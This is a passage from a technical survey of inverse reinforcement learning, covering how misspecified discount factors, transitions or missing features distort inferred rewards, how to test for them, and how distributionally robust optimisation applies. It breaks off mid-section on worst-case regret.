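Skalse and Abate showed in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor and transition rule don't guarantee a nearly correct inferred ranking, as they had presumed in 2023. If the analyst's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, no behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect the next state. An analogous theorem covers any error in the transition rule.

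The example for the discount factor has three states. From s₀ the demonstrator can go straight to s₂ or visit s₁ on the way. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.90 and the analyst assumes 0.95. Adding 90 to the reward for moving to s₁ and subtracting 100 from the reward for moving from s₁ to s₂ changes the demonstrator's value for the route through s₁ by 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so the behaviour stays the same. At the analyst's discount factor, the value of that route changes by 90 − 0.95 × 100 = −5.

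If the demonstrator prefers the detour by 1, the analyst will infer a reward that favours the detour by 1. But if the true reward includes this shaping, it favours the direct route by 4 at a discount factor of 0.95. Comparing the rewards at 0.90 does not solve the problem, because the inferred reward may itself contain shaping that cancels at 0.95 but not at 0.90.

The threshold of 0.5 follows from the triangle inequality. Large shaping terms with opposite signs give two possible true rewards that produce the same behaviour but are a distance of almost 1 apart. Any single estimate must therefore be about 0.5 or further from at least one of them.

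The transition theorem works similarly. Suppose an action leads to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability, but the analyst believes s₁ has a probability of 0.51. Adding 50 to the reward for reaching s₁ and subtracting 50 from the reward for reaching s₂ leaves the true average reward unchanged but raises the analyst's calculated average by 1.

Skalse and Abate also give an example with a larger error, in a grid whose opposite edges join. The ground is slippery, so an attempt to move right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One possible reward gives 1 for any rightward move, diagonal or straight, and −1 for any leftward move. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left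 and 0 for trying to go up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. If the analyst believes every move goes where intended, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

The smallest error that can reverse a preference depends on how large the hidden terms can be. In the three-state example, the change in value is the discount error times the amount subtracted at s₁. To reverse a preference of 1, that amount must exceed 20 when the discount error is 0.05, and 1,000 when the error is 0.001. The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it places no limit on the amount. If the analyst can cap the amount, the largest possible change in value in this example shrinks in proportion to the error.

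### When the error is in proportion to the fault in the model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measure the error in the reward as the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true reward parameters θ, and the error in the behavioural model as the KL divergence from the demonstrator's real policy to the assumed one.

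Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, a nearly correct model of the demonstrator can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model and any finite dataset, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose true parameters are so far from the inferred ones that the squared error exceeds half the largest possible value. In their example, the demonstrator chooses one number between 0 and 1. A parameter near 1 rewards high numbers, and a parameter near 0 rewards low ones. The demonstrator chooses 1, so the analyst infers a parameter near 1. The true parameter is near 0, but this demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the chosen number. Because the interval is so small, the demonstrator's policy hardly differs overall from the one the model predicts for the true parameter. Hong and colleagues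 consider this case unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fall on exactly the actions in the data.

Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some c > 0. They also assume that the data identify θ uniquely. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × KL(real policy ‖ assumed policy)

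with both policies evaluated at the true parameters and the divergence averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from the decomposition of the log-likelihood in the previous section. The average log-likelihood at the true parameters is below the highest value any model could reach by exactly this KL divergence, so the fitted parameters can improve on it by at most that amount. If the average log-likelihood curves downward at a rate of at least c, and the fitted parameters are at distance D from the true ones, then the improvement is at least cD²/2, so D² is at most 2/c times the divergence.

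In the commuter example, a model with the correct speed weight of +1 but no comfort term predicts the faster route on 73% of days. The commuter actually takes it on 41%, which gives a divergence of 0.23. The curvature between the fitted and true weights is at least 0.197, so the bound allows an error of about 1.5. The actual error of 1.38 is within the bound but large enough to reverse the sign of the fitted weight. The bound guarantees the right sign only if the divergence is below about 0.10.

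Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific faults. If the demonstrator has a wrong idea of the transitions, the divergence is at most 2|A|R_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over next states, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. For short-sighted demonstrators, a similar bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor. These bounds are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another makes the first bound 20, nearly a hundred times the divergence that reversed the commuter's sign.

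The concavity assumption can fail in ordinary problems. Hong and colleagues give a 3 × 3 grid in which going up is the best first step when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which a concave function cannot do. Their version of the assumption also requires every state to be informative about every parameter, but the argument above only requires the data as a whole to be.

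Experiments by Hong and colleagues in 2022 support the hopeful view in small problems. Each of three grids had a goal with an unknown reward above 1, a waypoint worth 1, and lava that could trap the agent. The agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the simulated demonstrators either underestimated this slippage or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the policy divergence. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad and the demonstrators either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning the game.

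For the test with people, Hong and colleagues collected landing attempts from ten players and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then gradually shifted the assumed model of the players from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, and the error in the inferred pad position fell.

This is encouraging, but the blend was certain to end at the right model, and an analyst improving a model by guesswork has no such guarantee. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, which largely rules out the shaping terms that the pessimistic theorems depend on.

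The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate exploit, and count 0.004 and −0.004 as nearly the same reward. Skalse and Abate object to both choices, and call strong log-concavity an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues left mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

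### Demonstrators who follow a nearby reward

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder guarantee in an appendix. In its method, the analyst chooses the transition rules under which to observe the demonstrator, so that the inferred reward will carry over to other environments. The main theory assumes that the reward is linear in known features, with bounded weights, and that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy for that reward at a known temperature.

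The appendix drops the requirement that the behaviour fit the true reward. Instead, the behaviour must be soft-optimal for some nearby reward in the same class, and that reward must be the same under every transition rule. With enough data, the value lost by using the inferred reward is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the usual sampling error, which shrinks with more demonstrations. The second is the value that the demonstrator's own behaviour loses under the true reward, which remains however much data there is.

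Skalse and Abate's characterisation allows this kind of demonstrator, who acts as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. But Villin and colleagues measure lost value, including the entropy bonus, rather than distance between rewards. By their measure, a wrong temperature loses value even when the ranking is right, because it changes how random the resulting policy is. The loss grows with the square of the relative error.

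Two sets of weights are "nearby" only if they differ by at most 1/(ηBH(H + 1)) in the directions that the demonstrations can identify, where η is the inverse temperature, B bounds the length of the feature vectors and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. In the paper's experiments, η = 20, B = 1 and H = 100, which gives a limit of about 0.000005 for weights whose length can be as large as 1. The limit comes from a worst-case argument and the method may tolerate much larger differences, but the proof does not cover them.

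The commuter would not qualify in any case. The fitted speed weight differs between networks, even in sign, so no single reward based on speed explains the commuter's behaviour on all of them.

### What restricting the rewards requires

Skalse and Abate's theorems take the worst case over every reward in a class, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if most rewards cause no trouble. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a smaller class might exclude all the bad pairs, and give the example of rewards that are nonzero for only one transition. For these rewards, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it may do no harm by that standard.

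Weaker restrictions on the reward help less. If the reward may depend on the state and action but not on the next state, the analyst can't move reward among next states, which rules out the grid example. But shaping is still possible, and for such rewards it cancels only under the correct transition rule. Limiting the reward to a short list of features excludes most shaping terms, and capping the feature weights limits the damage from the rest.

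The restricted class must exclude pairs of rewards that lead to similar behavior but rank policies differently, and the fitting method must return a reward from within the class. The class must also contain the true reward, and Skalse and Abate give this requirement as a reason why restriction is not straightforward. They also cover the case where an analyst can say only that the class probably contains the true reward. If it does so with probability at least 1 − δ, and the model is ε-robust within the class, then the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ.

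This knowledge is hard to get from the data, since the same behaviour fits rewards both inside and outside the class. The analyst also cannot simply learn the behavioural model along with the reward, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations does not separate the two. The restriction must come from outside knowledge, for instance that a courier has no reason to care which road they are on apart from travel time.

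When part of the objective is unrecorded, the true reward falls outside the class. Restricting the commuter's reward to speed alone rules out every shaping term in the earlier examples and makes the estimate stable. But it allows only two rankings besides indifference, favouring fast routes or favouring slow ones, and the commuter's real ranking is neither.

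## Checking demonstration data for missing information

An analyst who has recorded only speed can't directly see that the commuter also cares about comfort, but the data may contain signs of it. These signs are worth looking for before choosing a robust method, because some gaps can be fixed more simply, such as by recording one more variable.

### Different actions in the same situation

The simplest sign of missing information is that a demonstrator takes different actions in situations that look nearly identical in the record. The analyst can check for this by putting the features on a common scale, grouping similar recorded states, and counting how often the actions within a group differ. A policy that depends only on the recorded state gives every member of a group about the same action probabilities, so it cannot assign high probability to two different actions in the same group.

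In the original example, the commuter takes the faster route on 41% of days. At least three explanations fit this record:

- Hidden information: the commuter weighs comfort, which varies from day to day.
- Noise: the commuter mildly prefers slow routes, with a speed weight of −0.38, and chooses inconsistently.
- Several demonstrators: one person who always takes the faster route makes 41% of the trips, and another who never takes it makes the rest.

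If the days are independent and the record doesn't say who travelled, all three explanations produce the same distribution of data, so no statistical test can tell them apart. Recording names would let the analyst test the third explanation, because if it is true, each person always makes the same choice. The analyst needs a measurement of comfort, or an outside reason to think the commuter is consistent, to tell the other two apart.

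Information can also be missing without producing this evidence. If the faster route were always the less comfortable one and the commuter never made a mistake, the commuter would take the slower route every day. The record would be consistent, but the fitted weight on speed would still have the wrong sign.

### Gaps in the recording of the demonstration

A poor recording can make a consistent demonstrator look inconsistent. If a position sensor is off by 20 metres, it may place a driver before a junction one day and past it the next. The learner then lacks accurate information about the demonstration, but the reward's features may still be complete.

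Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, correct for such gaps when the analyst knows how the sensor errs, meaning the probability of each reading given what really happened. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature counts, but here nobody has observed them. The method estimates them in a loop:

1. Start from a guess at the reward weights.
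2. Use the policy those weights imply to calculate how probable each possible trajectory is, given the readings, and average the feature counts over those trajectories.
3. Fit new weights to the averaged counts, and repeat from step 2 until the weights settle.

The loop is an expectation-maximisation algorithm, which may stop at a local optimum. Bogert and colleagues tested it on a simulated fugitive who moves between 11 squares towards a safe house while a radio tower picks up signals from a hidden tracker. Readings get worse with distance, and a mountain range blocks many of them. With low noise, replacing each reading with its most likely square never improved with more data, and discarding the missed signals soon stopped improving. With high noise, the alternatives hardly improved after the first few trajectories. Only the new method learned accurately at both noise levels. *The Principle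 of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2023) generalises the idea to any message received through a noisy channel.

This correction can't recover the missing information about the commuter's comfort, because it averages over the possible trajectories in the model and none of them include comfort. A useful check is to imagine a perfect recording of every state and action in the model. Such a recording would solve the fugitive problem, but the commuter would still look just as inconsistent.

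### The smallest perturbation that explains the actions

If the recording is sound, the next step is to measure how much information might be missing. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) do this with minimum-perturbation IRL in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that demonstrators act nearly optimally given everything they know, which may include information missing from the dataset, such as a blood pressure reading that a doctor used to choose a treatment. The method finds the smallest amount of extra information that would make the recorded actions look near-optimal.

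Each trajectory n gets a latent factor zₙ, a list of numbers that stands in for whatever the record omits about that trajectory. The factor stays fixed throughout the trajectory, though it can encode information that changed along the way. The problem is to choose the factors and the reward so as to

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded state, aₙₜ the recorded action, π the optimal policy for the reward, and d a measure of mismatch, such as −log of the probability that π gives the recorded action. The constraint level ζ is the total mismatch the analyst will tolerate. If every factor is zero, the problem reduces to ordinary IRL, whose lowest achievable mismatch is ζ₀. Nonzero factors, which supply extra information, are necessary if and only if ζ < ζ₀. A factor could encode every action in its trajectory, which would fit the data perfectly but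 explain nothing, so the method looks for the smallest factors that keep the total mismatch within ζ.

The size of a factor has no meaning until the analyst fixes how it enters the reward. If the reward contained a term φz with a free coefficient φ, one could halve every z, double φ, and leave the reward unchanged. Benac and colleagues therefore use the form

r(z,x,a) = r̄(x,a) + Σₖ κ(x,μₖ)·z(k,a), with κ(x,μ) = exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2σ²)

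All trajectories share the base reward r̄. Each kernel κ is a bump of height 1 around a centre μₖ in the space of recorded states, and σ sets its width. The coefficient z(k,a) is the amount that trajectory n adds to the reward for action a at μₖ. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, counted once per trajectory however many decisions it affects. In the experiments the policy has a temperature of 0.3, so adding 1 to the reward for an action multiplies the odds of choosing it by e^(1/0.3), or about 28, ignoring any effect on later steps.

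The fitting has two phases.

1. Set every factor to zero and fit the base reward and the action values Q by maximum likelihood. Because there is no transition model, a penalty keeps Q close to satisfying the soft Bellman equations on the recorded transitions.
2. Freeze the base reward and fit the factors, the kernel centres and Q, with a penalty on the size of the factors. A further penalty keeps the Q values for a zero factor close to those from the first phase, so that any improvement has to come from the factors.

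The second phase replaces the limit ζ with a penalty weight, so the analyst controls the mismatch only indirectly. Because the base reward is frozen, the reported size is the smallest only for that base reward, and a different base reward might give a smaller one. Any bias in the base reward also remains. In the commuter example, the speed weight would still be −0.38 after both phases.

### What the perturbation sizes showed

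Benac and colleagues first tested the method in three simulated navigation tasks with 500 expert trajectories each. The expert starts at the bottom of a square, moves up to the centre, and then goes left or right depending on a hidden variable. The learner observes only the position. Two of the tasks add a second left-or-right decision, which depends on either the same hidden variable or an independent one.

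In the second test, a simulated expert decided each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The researchers hid different parts of the same dataset from the learner. The third test used real records from the MIMIC-IV database, covering 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour the clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table gives the share of recorded actions that each model predicted correctly. For the navigation tasks, it counts only actions in the regions where the hidden variable matters.

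| Task and what the learner saw | Ordinary IRL | With perturbations | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one decision | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two decisions, one hidden variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two decisions, two hidden variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Chemotherapy, all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Chemotherapy, two tissue measurements and time | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
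| Chemotherapy, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the size follows the number of hidden variables, not the number of decisions. The fitted factors formed two groups with one hidden variable and four groups with two, matching the true hidden values. Outside the regions where the hidden variable mattered, ordinary IRL predicted more than 99% of actions.

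In the chemotherapy example, the perturbations were larger when the learner saw less information. The final fit was also worst when the learner saw only the time, so the differences in size would probably have been greater if every case had been fitted to the same level of mismatch. The perturbations were concentrated where ordinary IRL predicted poorly, which in the time-only case was around months 3, 9 and 22. An analyst can use this pattern to choose which decisions to ask the clinicians about.

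In intensive care, adding weak predictors barely changed the size, while adding all the recorded variables more than halved it. This comparison between rows is more informative than the jump in accuracy. With 30 kernels and four actions, each stay has 120 coefficients to explain about 59 hourly decisions. The penalty pushes most of them towards zero, but they are fitted to the same actions they predict, so a large gain in accuracy is not surprising and doesn't show that the clinicians had hidden information.

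A large perturbation also doesn't show whether the expert used hidden information or the demonstrations were noisy. If the navigation expert had tossed a coin at the centre and kept to the result, the recorded trajectories would look the same and the method would report a perturbation of the same size. Assuming that demonstrators are near-optimal rules out the coin toss, but Benac and colleagues say that an analyst who trusts the data collection more than the doctors might prefer to explain the perturbation as noise. They also report no run in which the learner sees everything the expert saw, so one can't tell how large a perturbation noise alone would produce.

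The method measures how much information may be missing but does not recover it. The factors show where the actions need an explanation, but not whether that explanation is a laboratory result, a conversation with the family or a doctor's habit. Benac and colleagues suggest that a small size should increase confidence in later analyses, but this holds only for missing information that makes the actions look inconsistent. A commuter who always takes the slow, comfortable route would get a size of zero. Sizes also depend on the temperature, the kernels and the penalty weight, so they are comparable only between runs with the same settings. The method may also work poorly with many recorded variables, because placing the kernels then requires much more data.

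### When no reward in the class explains the behaviour

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) test the reward class directly in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which extends a method they first presented in 2018. They treat the rationality β in the Boltzmann model as unknown and estimate it together with the reward weights. If the best estimate of β is low for every reward in the class, then even the best-fitting reward makes the person's behavior look almost random, and the class is probably missing something.

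To make β comparable between rewards, Bobu and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1. They start with equal probabilities for all combinations of weights and β, and update them with each demonstration by Bayes' rule. The check signals that information may be missing if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights. They suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold, because the same value of β can mean different things in different problems.

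The test relies on the shrinkage in estimated β that an omitted factor causes. With speed as the only feature, the commuter's estimated β is 0.38, and adding comfort raises it to 2.24. But if comfort coincided with speed on 80% of days, the speed-only estimate would be 1.49, and an analyst might see nothing wrong.

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) give some theoretical support for the test. They prove that if the learner lacks a feature that matters, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature counts has a smooth boundary. In a finite decision problem this set has corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many rewards, including wrong ones, which is why the test misses the commuter who always takes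 the slow route. Haug and colleagues also show that when the omitted weights are small, the policy looks nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express, so minor omissions are hard to detect.

In the 2020 experiments, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward class had three features: efficiency, closeness to the table, and distance from the laptop.

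- When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights.
- When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the class did not cover, the estimate of β was low for all weights, as intended.
- From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the body also avoided the laptop. The robot confidently inferred from such a path that the person cared about the laptop.
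- When they kept the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the optimal path under the robot's model goes straight down. A single demonstration was therefore ambiguous, but all 12 together pointed to the correct weights with a reasonably high β.

The third case is the robot equivalent of comfort coinciding with speed. The fourth shows that the test's result can also depend on how people move. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish a wrong reward class from a wrong behavioural model. They add that a very flexible reward class, such as a neural network, can explain almost any single demonstration, so testing it requires many varied demonstrations.

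They also applied the idea to corrections people make by pushing the robot. The estimate of β compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A sideways push that lowers the cup a little is an inefficient way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. In a study with another 12 participants, the robot either learned equally from every push or gave less weight to pushes with a low β. The second approach brought the robot's motion closer to the desired one when the correction concerned a feature outside the class (p = 0.001), and made no significant difference when the feature was inside it. The robot did not learn the missing feature under either approach, but the second kept it from learning something false about the features it had.

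### What to do after a positive test

The most direct remedy is to record the missing variable. Benac and colleagues' perturbations show which decisions need explaining, and the demonstrators can often say what they were looking at when they made them. If a candidate variable is already in another database, the analyst can add it and check whether the perturbation size falls, as it did with the informative variables in the intensive care data.

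Sometimes the variable is in the data but the demonstrations provide little information about its weight. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the distance, or may care but have been busy keeping the cup upright. In their model, each feature has its own rationality βᵢ, and the behaviour depends only on the product of βᵢ and the weight, so a low value of either gives the same data. They compare each feature's variation across the demonstrations with its variation in simulations where the demonstrator does or does not optimise it. The robot then names the doubtful features and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward better than asking random questions or simply collecting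 more demonstrations. The method works only for features already on the robot's list.

A person can also teach the robot a new feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), when a correction gives a β below the threshold, the robot asks for several "feature traces", short movements that begin where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. It learns a function from these traces, adds it to the reward with an initial weight of zero, and updates the weight using the original correction. The experiments in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) collected 20 traces for most features and 40 for the more complex ones. If the low β came from a wrong behavioural model, though, the person has no missing feature to teach, and adding one would only hide the error.

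When several features are missing, Haug and colleagues' algorithm adds whichever one most reduces the teaching risk. This risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner can't see, after scaling the whole vector to length 1. For the commuter, it is 2/√5, or 0.89, when comfort is missing. If the learner matches the teacher's counts on the visible features exactly, their true returns can still differ by up to the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature counts. For separate features, the algorithm adds the one with the largest omitted weight. An analyst doesn't know these weights, so in practice the demonstrator has to rank the candidates.

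Even when nobody can measure the missing variable, the analyst may know something about the task. Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, add such knowledge as a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. One of their example rules is to reach a target and return home without ever leaving the road. They fit the reward and the policy by maximum causal entropy, while requiring the policy to obey the rule with at least a chosen probability λ.

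The problem is nonconvex because the learner sees only part of the state, so the algorithm solves a series of simpler approximations and reaches a local optimum. In a longer version of the paper, *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), the method handled problems with tens of thousands of states. Policies learned with the rule outperformed those learned without it, and the gap widened with fewer demonstrations.

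Djeumou and colleagues say that such rules only partly make up for the information the expert has and the learner lacks. A rule excludes policies that break it, but it doesn't show how the demonstrator trades off the remaining options. It can refer only to quantities in the model, although the learner need not observe them directly. A rule that the commuter must arrive by nine would exclude some bad routes, but a rule about comfort is useless until the model describes which routes are comfortable.

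## Choosing the ambiguity set and the criterion

When nobody can record the missing variable, an analyst can still look for a policy that does acceptably well whatever that variable turns out to be. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one way to do this. An ordinary decision problem assumes a single probability distribution P for an uncertain outcome Z and looks for the decision x with the lowest expected loss. DRO replaces P with an ambiguity set 𝒫, which contains every distribution the analyst wants to guard against, and solves

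min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x,Z)]

where ℓ(x,Z) is the loss from decision x when the outcome is Z. In terms of value instead of loss, DRO picks the decision with the highest worst-case expected value.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. DRO reduces to ordinary stochastic optimisation if the ambiguity set contains one distribution, and to robust optimisation if it contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. Robust optimisation ignores probabilities and guards against the worst outcome.

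Some caution is useful even when the estimated distribution has no systematic error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes the "optimizer's curse", in which minimising estimated loss favours decisions whose losses the data happen to understate, so the chosen decision tends to do worse than estimated.

In an example from Benac and colleagues, treatment A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is better for the rest. Doctors check blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset omits the readings. Ordinary IRL may then assign B a higher reward and treat a quarter of the choices as mistakes.

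Let the right treatment be worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A policy that optimises the inferred reward gives B to everyone and averages 0.75 per patient, while the doctors average 1. Suppose the policy will run at another hospital, where the analyst knows only that the share q of patients with low pressure lies between 0 and 0.6. The ambiguity set contains every distribution of blood pressure with q in that range, and the reference distribution has q = 0.25.

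### What may vary

An analyst who wants a robust result must first decide which distribution is in doubt. In IRL there are four main candidates:

- The demonstrator's behaviour. The actions may not follow the behavioural model, so the analyst fits the reward to the worst demonstrator consistent with the data.
- The hidden part of the reward. The demonstrator responds to something like comfort or blood pressure, and the analyst doesn't know how it is distributed.
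- The reward itself. Several rewards explain the record, and the analyst wants a policy that does reasonably well under all of them.
- The dynamics. Actions may have different effects where the policy will run than they had where the demonstrator acted.

A set of distributions can also be a set of rewards. In the treatment example, the average reward is q for A and 1 − q for B, so each distribution for the hidden pressure gives a pair of average rewards. These pairs range from 0 for A and 1 for B to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

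However, protecting against one kind of error does not protect against the others. For example, a route planner that allows for uncertain journey times but keeps the commuter's fitted weight of −0.38 on speed will still favour slow routes.

### The shape of the set

The oldest ambiguity sets use moment constraints. Such a set contains every distribution with a given mean, with a given mean and covariance, or with moments inside a stated range that allows for estimation error. These sets suit an analyst who has only summary statistics, such as each route's average comfort rating in a survey.

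Moment constraints allow very different distributions. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 25% of outcomes can lie two or more standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 5% for a normal distribution. The distribution that reaches this limit has 12.5% of outcomes exactly two standard deviations below the mean, 12.5% two above, and the rest at the mean. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann note that moment sets always include some implausible distributions that plentiful data would rule out, which led researchers to use balls around a reference distribution instead.

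A Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball contains every distribution Q for which KL(Q‖P₀) is at most the radius ρ. The reference distribution P₀ is usually the set of observed frequencies. Finding the worst Q looks like a search over infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula reduces it to a search over one number:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_P₀[exp(ℓ/λ)] }

One can think of an adversary who chooses Q to raise the expected loss but incurs a penalty λ for each unit of divergence from P₀. For a given λ, the adversary maximises E_Q[ℓ] − λ·KL(Q‖P₀). Setting the derivatives to zero shows that each outcome's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(ℓ/λ), and substituting these probabilities back gives the log term. The term λρ is the penalty at the divergence limit ρ, and minimising over λ finds the value at which the adversary's Q exactly reaches that limit.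 A lower λ shifts more probability towards outcomes with high losses. Rahimian and Mehrotra's review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives a duality result for the wider family of φ-divergences, which includes KL.

For the policy "always B", the loss is 1 for a patient with low pressure and 0 otherwise. With ρ = 0.274, the minimum is at λ = 0.665, where exp(1/λ) is 4.5. The odds of low pressure therefore rise from 1:3 in the reference distribution to 4.5:3 in the worst case. The probability of low pressure is then 0.6, and so is the worst-case loss.

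A Wasserstein ball measures how far probability has to move. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into another, so the analyst has to define a distance d between outcomes. The dual formula for the simplest version is

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ + E_P₀[ max over z of ( ℓ(z) − λ·d(x,z) ) ] }

Here x is an outcome drawn from the reference distribution, and z is the outcome to which the adversary moves it. The penalty λ now applies to each unit of distance. For each x, the adversary weighs the higher loss at z against the penalty for moving there. Kuhn and colleagues also show that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst-case expected loss exceeds the expected loss under the reference distribution by at most ρL.

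With two outcomes, the three shapes give practically the same set. A moment constraint that limits the share of low pressure to 0.6 allows shares from 0 to 0.6. If high and low pressure are a distance of 1 apart, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.35 around the reference share of 0.25 also covers 0 to 0.6. The KL ball of radius 0.274 covers 0.002 to 0.6. The choice of shape starts to matter when there are more outcomes, especially when some of them are missing from the record.

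### Outcomes missing from the reference distribution

A KL ball can't include a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome with zero probability under the reference distribution, as Gao and Kleywegt (2016) point out in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. The divergence contains the logarithm of the new probability divided by the reference probability, which is infinite when the reference probability is zero, so a larger radius doesn't help.

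Suppose some patients at the new hospital have dangerously low pressure, B causes them a loss of 10, and the old record contains no such patients. Let high, low and dangerously low pressure be the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The worst-case loss of "always B" is at most 1 over any KL ball around the old record, because the worst hospital the ball can contain is one where every patient has low pressure.

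A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 already includes the dangerous cases. The adversary's best move is to shift 5% of all patients from low to dangerously low. Each shifted patient adds 9 to the loss, so the expected loss rises from 0.25 to 0.70. In the dual formula, λ is 9, the extra loss the adversary gets per unit of distance.

This protection depends on numbers the analyst has to supply. The 0.70 comes from the assumed loss of 10 and the assumed positions on the line, and an analyst who had never thought of dangerously low pressure would have included neither. A Wasserstein ball can add new values only for variables already in the model, so if the data record only route speeds, no radius will produce a distribution of comfort.

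The KL ball's restriction is harmless when the ball is centered on the predictions of a Boltzmann or causal-entropy model. These models give every available action a positive probability, so the ball doesn't rule out any available action. A KL ball also doesn't need a distance between actions, which would be hard to define when the actions are medical treatments.

Another kind of set limits how many times more probable any outcome may become. If the limit is 1/α, the worst-case expected loss equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, so someone who optimises CVaR is already solving a DRO problem. With a limit of 2, the share of low pressure can rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the worst-case loss of "always B" is 0.5. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann describe a similar equivalence between worst-case expectations and a broad class of risk measures.

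### The radius

Kuhn and colleagues interpret the radius as the largest estimation error the analyst wants to guard against. At radius zero, the ambiguity set contains only the reference distribution. As the radius grows, a KL ball eventually includes every distribution on the recorded outcomes. A Wasserstein ball eventually includes every distribution on all the outcomes in the model, if the distances between those outcomes are bounded.

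A KL radius of 0.274 is hard for a doctor to interpret, so it helps to state the worst case it allows, here a hospital where 60% of patients have low pressure. A Wasserstein radius is easier to interpret if the distance has sensible units. In the two-outcome example, a radius of 0.35 allows up to 35% of patients to change category.

If the only problem is sampling error, the radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and the robust decision then approaches the ordinary one. But more records from the old hospital can't show how the mix of patients differs at the new one, so the analyst must choose the radius for that difference from outside knowledge, such as the new hospital's admission statistics.

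### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

DRO as defined above maximises the worst-case value. The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the value of the best policy for the true distribution minus the value of the chosen policy. In the treatment example, the two criteria lead to different policies.

Because the policy can't see blood pressure, it can only choose the probability b of giving B to each patient. Its value at share q is

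q(1 − b) + (1 − q)b

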